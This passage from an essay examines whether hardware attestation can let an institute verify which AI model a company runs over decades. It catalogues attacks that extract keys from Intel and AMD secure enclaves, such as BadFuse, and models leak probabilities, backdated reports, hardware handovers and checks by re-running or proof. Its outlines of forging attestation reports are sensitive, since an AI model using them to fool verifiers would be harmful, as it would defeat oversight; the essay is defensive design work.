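| 2018 | Foreshadow | SGX attestation key | Software | Microcode |
| 2019 | Plundervolt | Keys used by SGX programs | Software | Update |
| 2019 | Extraction of AMD's endorsement key | Signing key of first-generation EPYC | Control of firmware | None for those chips |
| 2020 | SGAxe | SGX attestation key | Software | Microcode |
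| 2021 | Voltage glitch on AMD's Secure Processor | Endorsement secrets, Zen 1 to 3 | Physical | None for those chips |
| 2022 | AEPIC Leak | SGX attestation key | Software | Microcode |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | Integrity of AMD virtual machines | Software | Microcode |
| 2024 | BadRAM | AMD launch measurements | Usually one visit, $10 | Firmware |
| 2025 | AMD microcode signatures | Control of the processor's instructions | Software | Microcode and firmware |
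| 2025 | WireTap | SGX attestation key | Physical, under $1,000 | None in microcode |
| 2025 | Battering RAM | SGX memory, AMD measurements | Physical, $50 | None planned by AMD |
| 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel PCK | Physical, under $1,000 | None in microcode |
| 2026 | StackWarp | Integrity of AMD virtual machines | Software | Microcode |
| 2026 | Gemini Lake wrapping key (claimed) | SGX root keys | Physical | None |
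| 2026 | Fabricked and Mior | AMD launch measurements | Software, including motherboard firmware | Firmware for Fabricked |
| 2026 | BadFuse | Root seed of AMD's Milan processors | Software | None planned |
| 2026 | DDRop | TDX launch measurements | Physical, $159 | Needs new hardware |

Other attacks took data while the attestation reports stayed accurate. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, which reconstructed users' prompts to a language model inside a TDX machine. The software looks up each piece of text in a table before the model processes it, and the host could see which parts of the table the software accessed. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports that an attacker who controls only the hypervisor can use Skyfall to read data from AMD's confidential virtual machines.

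BadFuse undid a five-year-old repair to AMD's Milan server processors, the first with SEV-SNP. In 2021 AMD disclosed an error in how these processors decrypt their firmware. The faulty code is in read-only memory, so AMD could not correct it and relied instead on its versioned signing keys, which let a verifier refuse reports from vulnerable firmware.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin used the old error to run their own code on a Milan chip's Secure Processor without opening the machine. The chip prevented software from reading the fuses that hold its root seed, the secret from which all the versioned keys are derived, but not from burning more fuses. By burning the fingerprint of their own public key into the chip, they could make it accept firmware they had signed and numbered 255, the highest possible version, which can compute the keys for every lower version.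 They also found a slower method that recovers the seed one bit at a time by checking after each burn whether the chip's keys have changed.

AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But the versioned keys were the remedy for that flaw, and anyone who has the root seed can compute all of them. The 2021 voltage glitch had already made Milan servers untrustworthy when their owners could open them and tamper with the hardware. BadFuse extends the problem to servers that have not been opened.

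defuse.ca suggested in 2023 that people should wait to rely heavily on TEEs until researchers were finding bugs that break attestation only about once every three years. In 2026 alone, researchers published at least five ways to forge reports from server processors: Fabricked, BREAKFAST, Mior, BadFuse and DDRop. It is reasonable to expect that someone will break a processor on sale today within the next ten years. Unmitigated Risk goes further and says hardware roots of trust have a "shelf life", because each generation of research has broken the previous generation of hardware. That is a fair summary of the past, although nobody has publicly extracted the fused secrets of an Intel server processor.

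The larger number of attacks in recent years is weak evidence that the chips are getting worse, because SEV-SNP and TDX are newer than SGX, more researchers study them, and AMD has published more of its design. These attacks also can't be used to calculate how likely a particular server's key is to leak in a given year, because researchers break a design on a few machines they own, and people who steal keys don't publish what they did. According to KU Leuven (2025), someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

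Device prices are just as hard to extrapolate. They fell from around $170,000 in 2020 to $159 in parts for DDRop in 2026, but these devices do different things, and prices can't fall much further. Knowledge of these attacks is more likely to keep spreading. De Meulemeester and colleagues released DDRop's circuit plans and firmware, so the next attacker can start from a working design.

### A hypothetical model of leaked keys

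Nobody knows how often keys leak, so the probabilities in this model are invented. The model is useful for comparing the rules a verifier might adopt.

Let *p* be the chance that somebody extracts a given machine's key in a given year. Suppose that leaks are independent and that a leaked key stays valid. Among *N* machines over *t* years, the chance that at least one key has leaked is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* · *t*)

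If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, *N* is the number of machines in the world that have one. With *p* = 0.0001 and *N* = 10,000, the chance that at least one key has been extracted is 63% after one year and over 99% after five. Intel and AMD have sold far more than 10,000 servers, so a verifier with this rule should assume that a forger can get a key.

If the institute accepts only one named machine, *N* is 1. The suspect owns that machine, so *p* should be higher, say 1% a year. After 30 years the chance is

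1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

If the institute replaces the machine every five years and refuses the old keys, the chance that the key currently in use has leaked falls to at most 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%. The chance that some key leaked during the 30 years is still 26%. Replacement therefore increases the institute's confidence in today's report more than its confidence in the whole history.

Now suppose the company has to run the model on machines from three vendors, and the institute believes a claim only if all three attest to it. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all three keys have leaked after 30 years is 0.26^3 = 1.8%. But suppose there is also a 0.2% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw common to all three. Over 30 years that adds up to 1 − 0.998^30 = 5.8%, and the total becomes

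1 − (1 − 0.018) · (1 − 0.058) = 7.5%

Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw, even though it is only one-fifth as likely in any one year as a leak from a particular machine. Replacing the hardware every five years would not reduce this part of the risk if the new machines had the same flaw.

Intel and AMD may not fail independently, because both chose deterministic memory encryption, which Sakurai largely blames for TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and neither protects against the stale data that DDRop exploits. However, a shared weakness did not always cause the same loss, since TEE.fail exposed Intel's PCK but not AMD's attestation key. Buying from both vendors therefore has some value, but less than the 1.8% figure suggests.

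The machines also have the same owner. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company decides to cheat, and that if it does, it has an 80% chance of breaking each machine. Each machine then has an 8% chance of being broken, and the chance of losing all three is 0.1 · 0.8^3, or about 5%. That is a hundred times higher than if the three were independent, when it would be 0.08^3, or about 0.05%. Using several vendors protects the institute much better from one vendor's mistake than from an owner who is prepared to attack every machine. That is a reason to pay for an independent custodian before buying a third brand of processor.

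### Backdated reports

The chip cannot certify the date of an attestation report. The only evidence of the date is the random number the institute sent, and anyone who has that number and the attestation key can later put the number into another report.

Suppose that in 2027 the company's server reports that it runs model A. In 2033 the company extracts the server's key. In 2040 a court wants to know which model the company was running in 2027, and the company produces a report for model B that contains the institute's random number from 2027. Both signatures are valid, and the court can't tell from the reports alone which one is older.

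AMD's key design makes backdating easier, because someone who steals the secret for one firmware version can compute the keys for all older versions. An attacker with the root seed of a Milan processor, as in BadFuse, could sign a report for whichever firmware version was current on the date they wanted to claim.

The institute can protect its genuine reports by having somebody else timestamp them before a leak. It can bundle each report with the institute's random number and verdict, the certificates and that day's revocation lists, then enter a hash of the bundle in a public log that several organisations copy. In the example, the court would find the hash of model A's bundle among the entries for 2027 and none for model B's. Each new entry should include the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry would alter every later one and anybody with a copy would notice.

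A timestamp shows only that a report existed on a certain day. If the company had already extracted its key by 2027, the logged report may be false too, and if the theft left no trace, nobody can date it. The theft could have happened before researchers published the attack, because the weakness already existed. Intel's server processors encrypted memory deterministically for years before WireTap, and an owner with expensive equipment might have exploited this. When a new attack appears, the institute has to reconsider old reports from that processor family, asking who had access to the machines and what the attack would have cost at the time.

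If a log's hash function or its operator's signature becomes doubtful, someone must timestamp the old entries again with a stronger method before anyone can forge them.

### Handing over to new hardware

If the model's weights don't change, the institute can check each new server without having to trust the old one. It recorded the hash of the tested weights in the first year, so it can require the new server to attest to the same hash.

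It does have to examine the new server's software, because new firmware and drivers change the measurement. This work is easy to neglect over decades. Unmitigated Risk blames the limited success of TPMs on the lack of a system for distributing the correct measurements, and cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of respondents called validating attestation their biggest obstacle. A new generation of GPUs may also need the weights in a different number format, which changes their hash. Somebody must then show that the converted weights came from the tested ones, for instance by converting them inside an attested program, and must test the converted weights again.

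A fresh start is not enough for a system that keeps learning, or one whose machines hold secrets such as a signing key. Its current state has no earlier hash to match, so the old machine has to vouch for the new one:

1. The institute examines the new machine's software and records the expected measurement.
2. The old machine asks for the new machine's report and checks it against that measurement.
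3. The old machine sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the new machine. It signs a statement that identifies the new machine and gives a hash of the data.
4. The institute checks both machines' reports and puts the statement in the public log.
5. The old machine erases its copy, and verifiers stop accepting it.

The handover has to happen while the institute trusts both machines. If the old one's keys have already leaked, a forger can sign the statement in step 3 and pass on his own data. It's safer to always keep machines from two vendors in service, so that if one vendor's chips fail without warning, the other machine can still attest to a replacement. The last step is also weaker than it looks, because the owner may have kept an encrypted copy of the old machine's storage and may be able to open it after a later break.

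Errors accumulate along such a chain. If handovers happen every five years and each has an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 89% after 30 years (0.98^6) and 67% after a century (0.98^20). A learning system should therefore have an independent record of its history, such as logged copies of its weights from each year, so that one bad handover doesn't make everything after it impossible to check.

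### Signatures that quantum computers could break

The signatures in Intel's and AMD's reports are secure only because ordinary computers can't work out a private key from its public key. A sufficiently large quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Every certificate contains a public key, so an attacker with such a computer could forge reports for every chip without touching any of them. If he worked out Intel's root key, he could also certify chips that don't exist. In the model, this is a shared flaw that affects every vendor at once. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but Intel's root certificate is valid until the end of 2049.

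In 2024, the American standards agency NIST published signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Intel's signing enclaves and the firmware of AMD's Secure Processor are software, so their makers could in principle switch them to a new scheme. The code in a chip's read-only memory that checks the vendor's signature on the firmware is harder to replace. If that check uses a signature that a quantum computer can forge, an attacker with such a computer can load his own firmware, as Shen and Qin could in BadFuse after burning in their own key. The owner would have to replace the processor.

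When the company buys a server meant to last until the 2030s, the institute should ask which signatures the server's read-only code accepts. For a time, the vendor could sign reports under both an old and a new scheme, so that a verifier could reject any report unless both signatures pass. Hashes are much less vulnerable to quantum computers than the old signatures, so a report that the institute logged before those signatures could be forged would keep its value as evidence if others had copies of the log.

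### Checks that don't depend on a secret in the chip

defuse.ca argues that no TEE can withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, because the data has to be somewhere inside the processor while the processor works on it. Its one exception is fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, and which it considered impractical for most uses in 2023. The institute could use other methods to check which model produced an answer.

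The simplest check is to run the model again. The company publishes a hash of each day's requests and answers, then the institute picks a random sample and runs it through its own copy of the tested model. The hash has to come first, because a company that knew the sample in advance could use the right model for only those requests. Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, since the checker can process the whole text at once and see how likely the tested model would have been to choose each word. The checker can't expect exact matches, because GPUs round their results slightly differently depending on how they group the work. A much smaller model should still be detectable, but a lightly compressed copy of the tested model could be hard to distinguish from the original.

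If the company used a smaller model for 5% of its answers, and the institute could recognise each substitution, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

The institute needs the weights for this, and the company may not want to hand them over. They could agree to put the weights in a confidential virtual machine on the institute's premises, but then the company would be the one worrying about interposers.

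A zero-knowledge proof avoids that problem. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a value that fixes them without revealing them. For each chosen answer, the company then produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights generated it. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The institute can check it on any computer, and the company can't defeat the check by tapping its own memory.

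Producing the proof takes the most computing. zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A GPU can do the run itself in well under a second, so the proof took at least a thousand times as long. Researchers have worked on faster methods since, but proofs still take too much computing for a large commercial service to prove every answer. Proving a sample is more realistic. Even if a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in a million would add only 1% to the company's computing.

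| Check | Extra computing | Main dependence | Who needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Around 1.5 to 3% on a well-configured server | Secrets in the chip, its maker and its custodian | Only the company's server |
| Re-running 1% of answers | About 1% or less | A complete record of answers | The checker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | At least 1,000 times the original run, per answer proved | The mathematics of the proof and a complete record of answers | Only the company |

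The company could leave some answers out of the published record, such as those to customers it served with another model. Customers can catch this if their software checks that each answer they received is in the record. Neither method keeps requests private or shows what else the company did with the weights. TEEs do keep requests private, at least against an operator without an interposer.

Some zero-knowledge proofs have weaknesses similar to those of hardware. Certain designs start from a secret that the people who set up the system must destroy. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, much as Intel could with its copies of the fused keys. Others rely on the same elliptic curves as attestation signatures, so a quantum computer could forge them. Some designs avoid both problems, but their proofs tend to be larger.

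Re-running the model is the check that stays reliable longest. If the institute archives the weights along with the logged requests and answers from 2027, it can repeat the check in 2060 on whatever computers exist then, even if an attestation key has leaked in the meantime. It still needs the timestamps, because a company that kept the tested weights could use them in 2059 to generate answers it never gave in 2027.
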